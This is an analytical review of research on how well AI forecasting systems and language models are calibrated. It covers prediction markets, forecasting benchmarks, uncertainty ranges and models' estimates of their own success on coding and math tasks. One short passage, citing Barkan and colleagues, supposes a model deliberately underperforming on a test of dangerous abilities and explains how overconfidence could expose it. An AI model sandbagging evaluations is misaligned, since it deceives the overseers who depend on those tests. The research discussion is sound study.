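The Metaculus scores are evidence against one kind of miscalibration, confident error. Suppose the professionals gave 10% to something that then happened and the bots gave it 1%. That question alone would put the bots 230 points behind, or 2.3 points per question when averaged over the 99 questions the two teams shared in spring 2026. Their actual deficit was 1.25 points per question, so the bot team can't have made many such mistakes relative to the professionals unless it made up for them elsewhere. The professionals did better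 on 64% of the questions, but the bots' overall score was close to theirs because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. This is reassuring about the team, but most users will have only one system, and the team's median of ten forecasts hides the occasional extreme figure from a single bot.

*Metaculus Q4 AI Benchmarking* checked calibration directly in the last quarter of 2024. It found that the top bot and the professionals were both well calibrated, but the professionals were more accurate because they better distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't. The professionals' median forecast was more accurate than the forecasts of each of the 32 bots that had answered more than half of the questions, and the difference was statistically significant for 29 of them.

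The calibration result is two years old and describes one bot, chosen because it won. A badly calibrated bot would have been less likely to win, so the other bots were probably less well calibrated. The spring 2026 analysis ranks bots by peer and head-to-head scores, which combine calibration with discrimination. More recent evidence on calibration alone comes from two studies of individual language models.

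### KalshiBench and its ambiguous question

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models on KalshiBench, a set of 300 questions from Kalshi, a regulated American exchange where people bet on events. All the questions closed in October or November 2025, after the models' stated training cutoffs, and 40% of the events happened. Expected calibration error ranged from 0.120 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Four of the five models had worse Brier scores than a forecaster who gave every event a 40% chance.

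GPT-5.2 gave 104 events a probability of 90% or more, averaging 96%, but only 34% of them happened. Nel also reports that 27.7% of the model's yes-or-no answers with more than 90% confidence were wrong, so about 72% were right. The 34% and 72% figures can both be correct only if many of those confident answers were "no".

The wording of the prompt may explain this. The model had to answer yes or no, then give a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the answer was "yes". But the prompt also stated that a model that is 70% confident should be correct about 70% of the time, which describes confidence in its own answer rather than the probability of the event. A model that is 95% sure the answer is "no" should write 5. If it writes 95, meaning that it is 95% sure of its answer, it is scored as if it had given the event a 95% chance of happening.

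The percentages GPT-5.2 gave were very probably its confidence in its answers, not the probability that the events would happen. It answered "no" 231 times but gave only one figure below 50%. If the figures were event probabilities, it gave an even chance or better to at least 230 events that it predicted would not happen. Also, as its figure rose from the 70s to the 80s to the 90s, the share of events that happened fell from 49% to 39% to 34%. Its answers, however, were right 72% of the time when the figure was in the 90s, compared with 65% overall.

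On this reading, GPT-5.2 was still overconfident, but much less so. Its average confidence was 80% and it was right 65% of the time, a gap of about 15 points, compared with the published calibration error of 39.5. In the top group, the gap shrinks from 62 points to about 24. This reading is an inference from the published totals, and checking the individual responses would show whether it is correct.

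The other models show the same mismatch to different degrees:

| Model | "No" answers | Figures below 50% | Published calibration error | Average confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.120 | 4.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.284 | 9.4 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.297 | 16.0 points |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.298 | 12.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.395 | 14.8 points |

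The last column avoids the mix-up because it treats forecasts of 5% and 95% alike, as 95% confidence in the answer. Errors can cancel out in this measure, so it cannot fully replace calibration error. By this measure, GPT-5.2 is no longer the worst, and DeepSeek-V3.2 looks much better. Only 31% of the events in DeepSeek's top group happened, but about 85% of its answers above 90% confidence were right, the best figure of the five. Claude Opus 4.5, whose two counts nearly match, has the lowest error on both measures.

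The mix-up also undermines two of the paper's other conclusions. Four models may have scored worse than the constant 40% forecast because the scoring reversed many of their figures. Nel's conclusion that extended reasoning harms calibration rests largely on GPT-5.2, which used it and came last. Metaculus's spring tournament had a cleaner test of reasoning, though it measured accuracy rather than calibration alone. In all eight pairs of bots that differed in how much reasoning the model did, the bot with more reasoning won.

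The evidence still shows that the models are moderately overconfident and that their confidence only weakly indicates which answers are wrong. GPT-5.2 averaged 77% confidence on its wrong answers, which implies about 82% on its right ones. That 5-point difference is small even given its narrow range of confidence. By a rough calculation, a perfectly calibrated forecaster that used the same confidence figures equally often would average about 13 points more on its right answers than on its wrong ones. The difference for the other four models ranged from 2 to 7 points.

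### Three thousand Polymarket questions

In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) asked four Claude models and two versions of Alibaba's older Qwen2.5 for a single probability on each of 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a large prediction market. The models saw only the question, with no news or market price. About half the questions resolved on or after 30 June 2025, which was meant to keep their outcomes out of the models' training data.

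On those later questions, the Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. A constant forecast equal to the share of events that happened would have scored 0.216, so the Claude models' error was 11% to 15% lower. The larger Qwen model was not clearly better than the constant forecast, and the smaller one was worse.

Li and colleagues also split Claude Opus's Brier score in the way Murphy proposed. The reliability term, which measures miscalibration, was 0.012, equivalent to a typical gap of about 11 percentage points between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Resolution was 0.034, out of a possible 0.215. Perfect recalibration would therefore have improved the Brier score only from 0.193 to 0.181. Most of the remaining error came from a limited ability to distinguish events that would happen from those that would not.

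KalshiBench gives similar results for Claude Opus 4.5, the model least affected by the mix-up. Applying Murphy's split to Nel's figures gives about 0.020 for reliability and 0.034 for resolution. With only 300 questions in ten bins, chance adds roughly 0.007 to each, so the true calibration error may be close to the Polymarket result. Because the two studies used different questions and slightly different models, their agreement makes it less likely that either result is due to its particular set of questions.

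Claude Opus also seems to have been more cautious about events it could not have seen. On questions that resolved before 2025, many of which its training could have covered, its resolution was higher (0.048) but its calibration was worse (0.023) than on later questions. This is better for users than the reverse, because the probabilities did not become less trustworthy when the events were new. But the uncertainty ranges for the two periods overlap, so the better calibration on later questions could be due to chance.

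Upgrading to a newer or more expensive Claude model did not significantly improve accuracy in this test, and Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.1, by 0.009. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a training cutoff in January 2026, so its training data may include the outcomes of some later questions, but it scored no better than the rest. The subject of the question mattered more than the choice of Claude model. Opus 4.1, for example, scored 0.123 on weather and 0.205 on sports. Some of these differences rest on very few questions. Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.229 on the same 34 questions about geopolitics, which are too few to show whether either model is reliable on that subject.

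The Claude models also tended to be wrong about the same events. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.75 on the later questions, up from 0.53 on the earlier ones. Similar probabilities from three Claude models are therefore only slightly better evidence than a probability from one. Li and colleagues suggest that the models all hedge towards the usual frequency of such events, which would explain both their decent calibration and their weak discrimination.

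### Copying the market

An AI system that can see a market price can easily appear well calibrated by repeating it. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reports on an analysis of about a million questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The analysis found that collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. A system that copied these forecasts would share their good calibration and their bias.

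GPT-4.5 largely copied the market prices that ForecastBench shows entrants in its main tournament. Bastani and colleagues, who organise the benchmark, reported that 26 of the model's 122 forecasts matched the price exactly and that the median difference was half a percentage point. The prices were typically ten days old by the deadline, so copying live prices would have been more accurate.

In July 2026, Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the parity announcement had not addressed whether the leading systems forecast independently or simply collected market prices, which nobody had established. It also said that some of the "market questions" on which Cassi's system led could be answered from a database, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Both points are fair, despite Good Judgment's commercial interest.

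The benchmark addresses copying with a separate Baseline leaderboard, where models get no market prices or tools. Bastani and colleagues found that models were improving faster on market questions there, by 0.036 Brier points a year, than in the tournament, at 0.015. This shows that language models are not improving only because they copy better. These results don't show how Cassi's system would do without prices, because engineered systems compete only in the tournament. The institute has told Dominus that it plans to retire the Baseline leaderboard.

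The institute runs its own simple models on the same questions with and without the price. Dominus reports that these models score 51.5 on the Brier Index without the price and 68.1 with it. Always answering 50% would score 50, and submitting the displayed price unchanged would score 70.9. The models therefore depended on the price, and their changes to it slightly lowered the score.

Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6, so neither could have reached its score by copying the displayed market price. Even copying the more recent price from the day of the deadline would have scored only 72.3. It is less certain that either knows more than the market. Each beats the deadline price by a statistically significant margin when tested alone, but not after a correction for the 527 entries that Dominus tested. Dominus argues that the correction is unnecessary for these two because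 other people had singled them out beforehand. This argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the benchmark included from the start as the human standard, but weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it was already leading on much of the same data.

The superforecasters also had the market prices, and one wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right. Relying on market prices is fine for a user who only wants the best available number. But a calibration record built on those prices is little guide to how the system will do on questions that no market covers, such as whether a particular supplier will fail or a local truce will hold. Half of ForecastBench's market questions also have a price within 5 points of 0% or 100%, so much of such a record would come from questions that traders considered nearly settled.

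This objection applies less to the Metaculus tournaments. The professionals' forecasts were hidden, so the bots could not copy the people they were competing against, though a bot with web search could still look for a betting price on a similar question.

### Bare models and engineered systems

The strongest accuracy results come from Cassi's system and the leading Metaculus bots, which have elaborate scaffolds around their models. The best calibration evidence comes from KalshiBench and the Polymarket study, which tested bare models that received a question and replied.

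Metaculus measures some of the difference that engineering makes by entering its own simple bots, which share a prompt of about 30 lines. Each bot searches the news once, makes five forecasts and combines them, so it has more help than a bare model. One based on OpenAI's o3 came second out of 96 in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026 the best of them came 18th out of 173, and for the first time none reached the top ten. The winning bot that season ran several kinds of research in parallel, including taking screenshots of the web pages that would settle each question. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that good engineering improves results as much as about nine months of progress in the underlying models, provided the model is already strong. Alexander estimates that bare models are about six months behind the specialised systems.

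These estimates concern accuracy, and the gap in calibration could be larger or smaller. Engineering can improve calibration directly. Metaculus reports that most winning bot makers average several forecasts, apply a correction to the result, and limit how close to 0% or 100% it can go, which suggests they do not trust the models' raw probabilities. But the quality of a correction depends on the past questions it was fitted to, and a system whose maker never checked it against outcomes may be no better calibrated than the model inside it. In a survey after the spring tournament, bot makers disagreed about whether adjusting the final probabilities helps.

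Recalibration can also change whether a model appears to forecast better than people. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus review of 11 analyses, describes a backtest on 177 questions in which a language model's Brier score was 0.0999, worse than the human crowd's 0.0952. After a standard recalibration of the model's forecasts but not the crowd's, the model's score was 0.0934, better than the crowd's.

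## Do models give wide enough ranges for uncertain quantities?

A forecaster can express uncertainty about an amount, such as the number of people who will flee a war, with a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability. Coverage is the share of a forecaster's ranges that contain the true value, so calibrated 90% ranges have coverage of about 90%. In most recent tests, language models' ranges were too narrow, with coverage well below the requested level.

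### Scoring a range

Coverage alone is easy to game. A range of −1,000% to 1,000% for inflation will contain the true value but is useless. Aiming for exactly 90% coverage doesn't solve this, because a forecaster can reach it by giving nine absurdly wide ranges and one impossible one.

Robert Winkler, who worked with Murphy on weather forecasts, proposed a score in 1972 that penalises width as well as misses. For a range from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the true value with probability $1-\alpha$:

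$$\text{Interval score} = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha} \times (\text{distance of the true value outside the range})$$

Lower scores are better. For a 90% range, $\alpha$ is 0.1, so each unit of a miss adds 20 points to the score. If the true value is 150, the range 100 to 140 has a width of 40 and misses by 10, so it scores 40 + 20 × 10 = 240. The range 90 to 160 contains the value and scores 70. If the true value were 120, both ranges would contain it, and the narrower one would score better, with 40 against 70.

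*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof that this is a proper scoring rule. Raising the lower bound by one unit reduces the penalty for width by 1 point but adds a penalty of 20 points if the true value lies below the bound. The two effects balance on average when the chance of that is 5%. The same holds for the upper bound, so a forecaster does best by leaving 5% of its probability on each side, which is an honest 90% range.

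### A thousand questions from the news

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 numerical questions that a program generated from news articles. The questions resolved between September 2025 and January 2026. One was about the silver supply deficit in 2025, which was 117.6 million ounces. The models gave 90% ranges in three settings: with the question alone, with some background information, and with a tool for searching a fixed archive of about 320,000 articles. The archive covered January to August 2025, to keep the outcomes out of the search results.

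Even with search, no model reached 90% coverage. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, followed by xAI's Grok 4 at 76.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest reported figure, 61.5%. A 90% range should miss the true value one time in ten, so Gemini's ranges missed about twice as often as they should have and DeepSeek's nearly four times as often. With 1,000 questions, chance would move these figures by only 2 or 3 points.

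The shortfall may be larger on real forecasts, because models could probably answer some of these questions from memory. Qin and Andriushchenko tried to remove such questions, but two of the three examples they print seem to be of that kind. One asks how much climate finance developed countries had agreed to provide each year by 2035, a figure they settled in November 2024. The other asks for the death toll from an Air India crash in June 2025, which news reports already gave as 260 in July.

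Coverage also depended on the size of the answer. Most models had coverage above 80% when the answer was between 1 and 10, but most were below 65%, and several below 50%, when it was above 100,000. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models have trouble judging scale.

The interval scores in QuantSightBench suggest that some misses were enormous. The benchmark applies Winkler's formula to logarithms, so a range from 1 million to 2 million counts as no wider than one from 100 to 200. GPT-5.4 averaged 7.32. If every range had contained the true value, an average that high would require upper bounds typically about 1,500 times the lower ones. Mistaken units are one possible cause. A model that answers in thousands when the question asks for millions can miss by a factor of 1,000, which adds 138 points to the score for that answer. Such slips in 5% of answers would account for almost the whole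 average. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) had to exclude a small model from its main analysis because the model misread units. If unit errors are common in QuantSightBench too, part of the shortfall comes from misreading the question rather than misjudging the future.

More reasoning usually raised coverage. In the setting with background information and no search, coverage for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 65% at low effort to 73% at high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gained 2 or 3 points. GPT-5.1 peaked at 78% at medium effort and fell to 76% at high effort, though a difference that small may be chance. Search mainly helped the weaker models. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 had slightly lower coverage with the search tool than at any effort level without it.

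Three of the models gave wider ranges when the requested confidence level rose from 80% to 90% and then 95%, but not by enough, so the gap between the requested level and actual coverage grew. When the prompt didn't specify a level, coverage fell from 75% to 68% for GPT-5.4 and from 74% to 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. Someone who asks a chatbot for "a range" without specifying a level will therefore probably get a narrower one.

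### Other kinds of quantity

Results vary widely with the kind of quantity. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) covers forecasts of effects reported in economic studies, and *Predictive Credit* (2026) covers forecasts of machine-learning experiments. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) covers estimates of population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. Epstein and colleagues asked for orders of magnitude, such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania.

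| Study | Requested level | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* | 80% | 74.7% to 82.9% for five models, 65.3% for GPT-5.1 |
| *Predictive Credit* | 80% | 45.8% to 53.5% |
| Hobor and colleagues | 95% | 9% to 44% |
| Epstein and colleagues | 99% | about 65% on average |

The economics result shows that models' ranges are not always too narrow. Only GPT-5.1 fell short of 80% by more than chance could explain. Yet GPT-5.1 was one of the better models in QuantSightBench, so a model that does well on one kind of quantity may do poorly on another.

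The wording of the questions may partly explain the very low figures from Hobor and colleagues. In their sample question, they ask for "a 95% confidence interval", which in survey research usually means the margin of error from sampling. For a 20% share in a survey of 500 people, that margin is about 3.5 percentage points either way, no matter how little the forecaster knows about the answer. A model that gave this margin would look extremely overconfident. Renda and colleagues used some of the same data sources but told models to express their uncertainty about the population figure itself. Their models, which were older, were overconfident about health and company finance but underconfident about the labour market. The studies differ in too many other ways to show how much the wording mattered.

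Hobor and colleagues also found that more reasoning made the ranges wider relative to the estimates without significantly improving coverage, so the gains from reasoning in QuantSightBench may not extend to other tasks.

Epstein and colleagues found that asking models for more certainty barely changed how often their ranges contained the true value. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini had 63% coverage when they requested 90%, 59% when they requested 95%, and 64% when they requested 99%. They suggest that a model uses only part of the range of possibilities it has inferred. If that part held 65% of the probability, coverage would be about 59%, 62% and 64% at the three levels, close to the observed figures. They also built ranges from the probabilities the model assigned to different numbers as its next word, and these had coverage of 85%, 89% and 90%. The model's internal probabilities therefore reflected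 much more uncertainty than its written ranges did. However, these were small models from 2024 and 2025, and the larger ones in QuantSightBench did widen their ranges on request.

Models also give ranges that are too narrow when they analyse data rather than forecast. *CausalDS* (2026) tested how well they estimate the effect of one variable on another from a dataset. Every model's 95% ranges contained the true effect less than 95% of the time, and most models fell well short. In a breakdown by data quality, the ranges contained the true effect 79% of the time with clean measurements and 29% of the time when the data contained only badly distorted proxies for the relevant variables. Most of the ranges that missed were centred in about the right place but too narrow. The models evidently allowed too little for the chance that the data were misleading.

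### Do the ranges widen when a model knows less?

Even if all of a model's ranges are too narrow, the widest ones may still mark its least reliable estimates.

Qin and Andriushchenko report that all the models they tested gave wider ranges when their estimates were further off, and they take this as a sign of partial self-knowledge. This is weak evidence because they divided both the width of the range and the error by the true value, using the middle of the range as the model's estimate. Suppose a model answers every question with 80 to 120. If the true value is 100, the relative width is 0.4 and the relative error is 0. If the true value is 20, the relative width is 2 and the relative error is 4. Wider ranges would appear to go with larger errors, although the model gave the same range both times. The models also gave a median, and measuring errors from it and comparing them with widths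 on a logarithmic scale would avoid the problem.

Across all models, coverage fell from about 86% when a model searched once to 65% when it searched five times. Qin and Andriushchenko attribute this to harder questions, which is plausible because the models decided when to stop searching. But a calibrated forecaster has 90% coverage on hard questions too, because it gives them wider ranges. If the explanation is right, the models responded to difficulty by searching again but did not widen their ranges enough. Users could then treat a long search as a warning that the final range is too narrow.

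Alternatively, reading more articles may have made the models overconfident, or the weaker models may have searched more. Randomly assigning the number of searches within each model could test both explanations.

Other studies give mixed evidence on whether models give wider ranges when their estimates are worse. In the economics study, wider ranges generally went with larger absolute errors. Renda and colleagues found that a model's stated uncertainty was a good guide to its errors on health statistics, but not reliably on company finance or the labour market. In one set of forecasts in *Predictive Credit*, the average range for accuracy doubled from 4.6 to 9.4 percentage points between conditions, but coverage rose only from 59% to 61% because the extra width went mostly to the wrong estimates. Models can therefore identify their poor estimates to some extent, but this ability depends on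 the subject, and users cannot assume it on a new one.

### Are people any better?

People are strongly prone to excessive certainty about their answers, which psychologists call overprecision. Moore and Healy report that when researchers ask for 90% ranges on questions such as the length of the Nile, fewer than half of the ranges contain the answer. Business experience doesn't eliminate the problem. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock-market returns from executives over ten years, and the 80% ranges contained the actual return only 36% of the time. Like the models that searched more on hard questions, the executives reacted to uncertainty, but not by enough. They lowered the bottom of their ranges when markets were uncertain, but those ranges still contained the actual return least often.

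A forecaster can get the middle of a range right and still make it too narrow. In *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020) found that chief financial officers' forecasts of market returns were unbiased on average, but their ranges were far too narrow. In *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues conclude that people are aware of gaps in their knowledge but don't know how to spread their probabilities to allow for them.

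Some professionals do better. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, reports that economic forecasters' stated uncertainty matched the size of their errors for forecasts up to a year ahead, but not for longer ones.

Narrow ranges may also be reasonable in conversation. A post co-written by the philosopher Mandelkern argues that people give up some accuracy to be more informative, since "between 60 and 80 million" is a more helpful answer about Britain's population than "between 1 million and 1 billion". This could help explain why models gave narrower ranges when the prompt specified no confidence level, but it is a weak justification for narrow ranges that the model has labelled 90%.

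Like people, models also tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, reversed the usual task by fixing the width of the range and asking for the probability. Eleven models guessed a person's age at death from their sex and current age, then gave the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Their confidence averaged 34% for the one-year margin, where the true chance was 10%, and 81% for the 20-year margin, where it was 92%. A general instruction to be less confident would therefore have made the 20-year answers worse. The five reasoning models did much better than the other six, with an average calibration error of 0.04 against 0.15. However, published life tables contain the probabilities for this task, and no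 such table exists for most forecasts.

Coverage in QuantSightBench was higher than the figures for people, but this doesn't show that models are better at setting ranges, because the people answered different questions and the models could search the news. The Social Science Prediction Platform's *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models* describes a fairer comparison that is under way. Moore asked both people and models to guess how others had answered a survey, and then to estimate how well they had done. The platform collected predictions of the result until 30 November 2026.

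## Can models tell in advance where they will succeed?

A model that gives itself an 80% chance of completing a task is making a forecast about itself, and researchers can score its calibration and discrimination like any other forecast's. Most studies ask for confidence after the model has answered. This can stop a user from relying on a bad answer, but the time and money are already spent, and some failures do irreversible damage. Confidence stated in advance can prevent the attempt. If success gains $G$ and failure loses $L$, an attempt produces a gain on average only when the chance of success is above $L/(G+L)$. When a failure loses nine times what a success gains, that threshold is 90%. A model that reports 90% confidence but succeeds 60% of the time would then lose an average of $3G$ per attempt.

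Deciding whether to attempt a task at all requires calibrated estimates of the chance of success, but inflated estimates can still help in deciding which tasks to attempt first, as long as they rank the tasks well. In most tests so far, models' estimates have been much too high but have ranked tasks somewhat better than chance.

### Predicting success on coding tasks

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python programming tasks in a single attempt. They told the models not to solve the task yet and warned that a later failure would be "a very costly mistake". The models attempted the tasks separately from making these estimates.

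Every model overestimated its success rate, despite the warning. Most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed at them. Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's GPT models did not consistently improve with greater general ability. More capable Claude models, from Anthropic, were less overconfident and apparently better at ranking, though most Claude models still ranked tasks less well than several Llama and GPT models.

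Barkan and colleagues turned off extended reasoning for this experiment because a model could otherwise have solved the task in its hidden reasoning before giving its "advance" estimate. The results therefore cover only estimates made without extended reasoning, and models that reason first might do better.

### Nine contracts at a dollar each

In the second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine contracts, each to write a piece of code. A correct solution earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. It had access to its earlier decisions, its code and the results.

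The model could solve half of the tasks on offer, so accepting everything and declining everything both gave an expected profit of zero. Perfect self-knowledge would earn an average of 50 cents per contract. In general,

$$\text{Expected profit per contract} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of solvable tasks accepted} - \text{share of unsolvable tasks accepted})$$

A model that accepts 80% of the solvable tasks and 20% of the unsolvable ones earns 30 cents per contract. If it accepts 98% and 94%, respectively, it earns 2 cents. Its confidence might rank the tasks equally well in both cases, but in the second it accepts so many tasks that it makes little use of that ranking.

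Accepting fewer contracts explains most of the difference between the models that learned to make money and those that didn't. Claude Sonnet 3.5 at first accepted far too many contracts, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half, and its profits rose, although it got no better at ranking the tasks. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its confidence or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to make much larger profits, mainly by accepting fewer contracts. Claude Opus 4, a larger model than the Sonnets, did worse than all of them.

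After eight contracts, every model was still overconfident, stating an average chance of success above 50%. The instructions told models that accepting a contract and failing "indicates that you were overconfident". GPT-4.1 therefore responded to neither this advice nor its own results, and the models that did respond might have learned less without the advice.

The choice of tasks also made the test easier in one respect. Most of the models were tested on tasks that either every model had solved or every model had failed. A model could therefore do well by recognising which tasks were hard for language models in general, without knowing anything about its own strengths.

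### Rational decisions from inflated estimates

Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' decisions were consistent with their stated chances of success. For each level of accumulated profit, they looked for a threshold probability above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined. These thresholds accounted for nearly all of every model's decisions. The models acted fairly consistently on their estimates and lost money mainly because those estimates were too high.

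The thresholds also give a measure of risk aversion. A bettor who cares only about average profit would accept any contract with more than a 50% chance of success. If $p$ is the model's threshold and $u(w)$ is the value it places on having a profit of $w$ dollars, then at the threshold it should be indifferent between accepting and declining:

$$p\,u(w+1) + (1-p)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

At a threshold of 70%, for example, losing a dollar counts about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as much as gaining one. All the models were risk-averse by this measure, so a modest fall in stated confidence could greatly reduce the number of contracts a model accepted, as it did for Sonnet 3.5.

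Barkan and colleagues have weaker evidence than it seems for describing the decisions as approximately rational. One of their two tests was whether the value a model placed on money always rose with the amount. No model could have failed this test, because the equation guarantees that result for any threshold between 0% and 100%. The consistent thresholds do support the description, but models gave the percentage and the decision in the same short reply, which makes the two likely to agree.

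The apparent risk aversion may instead be a correction for overconfidence. A model that has failed several contracts it rated at 80% might sensibly decline the next one it rates at 80%, because its earlier estimates were too high. It would look risk-averse to an observer who took its estimates literally.

Overconfidence can make some kinds of AI misbehaviour easier to detect, a protection that better self-knowledge would remove. Barkan and colleagues give the example of a model that deliberately underperforms on a test of dangerous abilities. Suppose it believes it could answer 90% of the questions but could really answer 60%. If it aims for 45% by failing half of the questions it thinks it can answer, it will score only about 30%, and a score that far below its ability may arouse suspicion.

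### Does confidence improve as the work proceeds?

An agent, a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, learns more about the task as it works, so its estimate of success should become more accurate. Barkan and colleagues tested this on 499 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real programming problems. An agent could take up to 70 actions, such as running a command or editing a file, and estimated its chance of success after each one.

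All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models and settings tested, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models got better at ranking tasks by their chance of success in the early steps, but then became worse at it than when they started. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they eventually completed, which helped separate successes from failures, but it also rose slowly on tasks they eventually failed, which erased the gain. Several of them ranked tasks better again when asked to reflect on the finished work. Most of the OpenAI models improved at ranking as they worked. Models that used extended reasoning did no better than the others, which surprised the researchers.

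Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, ran a similar test with newer models on 100 harder software tasks. A separate copy of the same model made each estimate. Copies that made estimates before the work began could read the code but not run or change it. Later copies saw the partial or finished work.

| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate three-quarters through | Estimate after |
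|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 17% | 61% |

Here confidence fell during the work, whereas it rose with the Sonnet models. But it fell by about the same amount in successful and failed attempts, so the drop did little to show which attempts would fail. The direction may have differed because Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy of the model to look for signs of confusion in unfinished work, while Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work.

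Seeing the finished work did not clearly help either. The AUROC for separating successes from failures was 0.62 before the work and 0.58 after it for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5, and 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro. AUROC fell for all three models, but none of the differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. In one case, the advance estimate of success was 45%, with a warning that the agent might not find the exact name of a browser setting. The reviewer raised the estimate to 82% after seeing a tidy solution that had in fact failed.

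The models' predictions were unreliable even when all three agreed. Before the work began, they made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

Estimates made early in a task may reflect its general difficulty more than how the attempt is going. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) separates the two by having small agents repeat the same simulated household tasks. In the first few steps, two untrained agents' confidence distinguished easier tasks from harder ones well (AUROC of about 0.83 for both), but it was worse at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task (only 0.61 and 0.46). Over the whole attempt, both reached about 0.65, but counting the steps taken so far did better, at 0.75 and 0.68. Such confidence may help someone choose which tasks to assign, but it is a poor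 guide to when an agent should stop.

### Eighty-seven open conjectures

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested self-knowledge on problems that, unlike coding tasks, had no known solutions. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, they asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses calculus to study curved shapes and spaces. The model had to give itself at least a 50% chance of settling each one in one or two focused sessions. It tried to prove or disprove all of them between 12 August and 1 September 2026.

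The researchers excluded eight problems that already had solutions when the model gave its estimates and five with faulty statements. On the other 87, the model's average estimated chance of success was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. It solved nine, or 10.3%, and the researchers confirmed these with the proof-checking program Lean.

| Stated chance | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
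| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 0 |

The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 the model would have scored by answering 50% every time. In Murphy's decomposition, miscalibration accounts for about 0.27 of the score. The AUROC was 0.714, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

The ranking could save a good deal of effort. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more (23.5%) and five of the other 70 (7.1%). A mathematician with time to try only 17 problems could expect about two solutions from a random selection, but would have got four by choosing the problems the model rated highest.

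With only nine successes, the size of this advantage is very uncertain. If the ratings had contained no information, the top 17 would have included four or more of the nine successes about 7% of the time. By a standard approximation, the 95% range for the AUROC is roughly 0.52 to 0.91. The successes were also not independent, since one line of argument settled two linked problems and another settled three. Effort per problem was not fixed, so the model's ranking would have looked better if it worked harder on the problems it had rated highly.

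The model chose these problems itself, so it was probably more overconfident about them than it would have been about conjectures chosen by someone else, because anyone picking the most promising items from a large pool tends to pick ones they have overrated. The request for 100 problems may also have encouraged it to inflate its estimates, since each problem needed at least a 50% chance. Nearly half of the 87 were in the lowest band, with an average estimate of 52.5%, which is consistent with the model raising its estimates to qualify. But inflation to reach 50% cannot explain all of the overconfidence, because the model solved only seven (16%) of the 45 problems it rated at 60% or more, where its estimates averaged about 70%.

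The choice of problems may have lowered the model's measured discrimination. The list left out every problem the model thought it was unlikely to solve, and those might have been the easiest to tell apart from the ones it could solve. The experiment by Khaitan and colleagues doesn't show whether the model would have ranked a full range of problems better, or whether it wrongly rejected some it could have solved.

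### Dividing a limited budget

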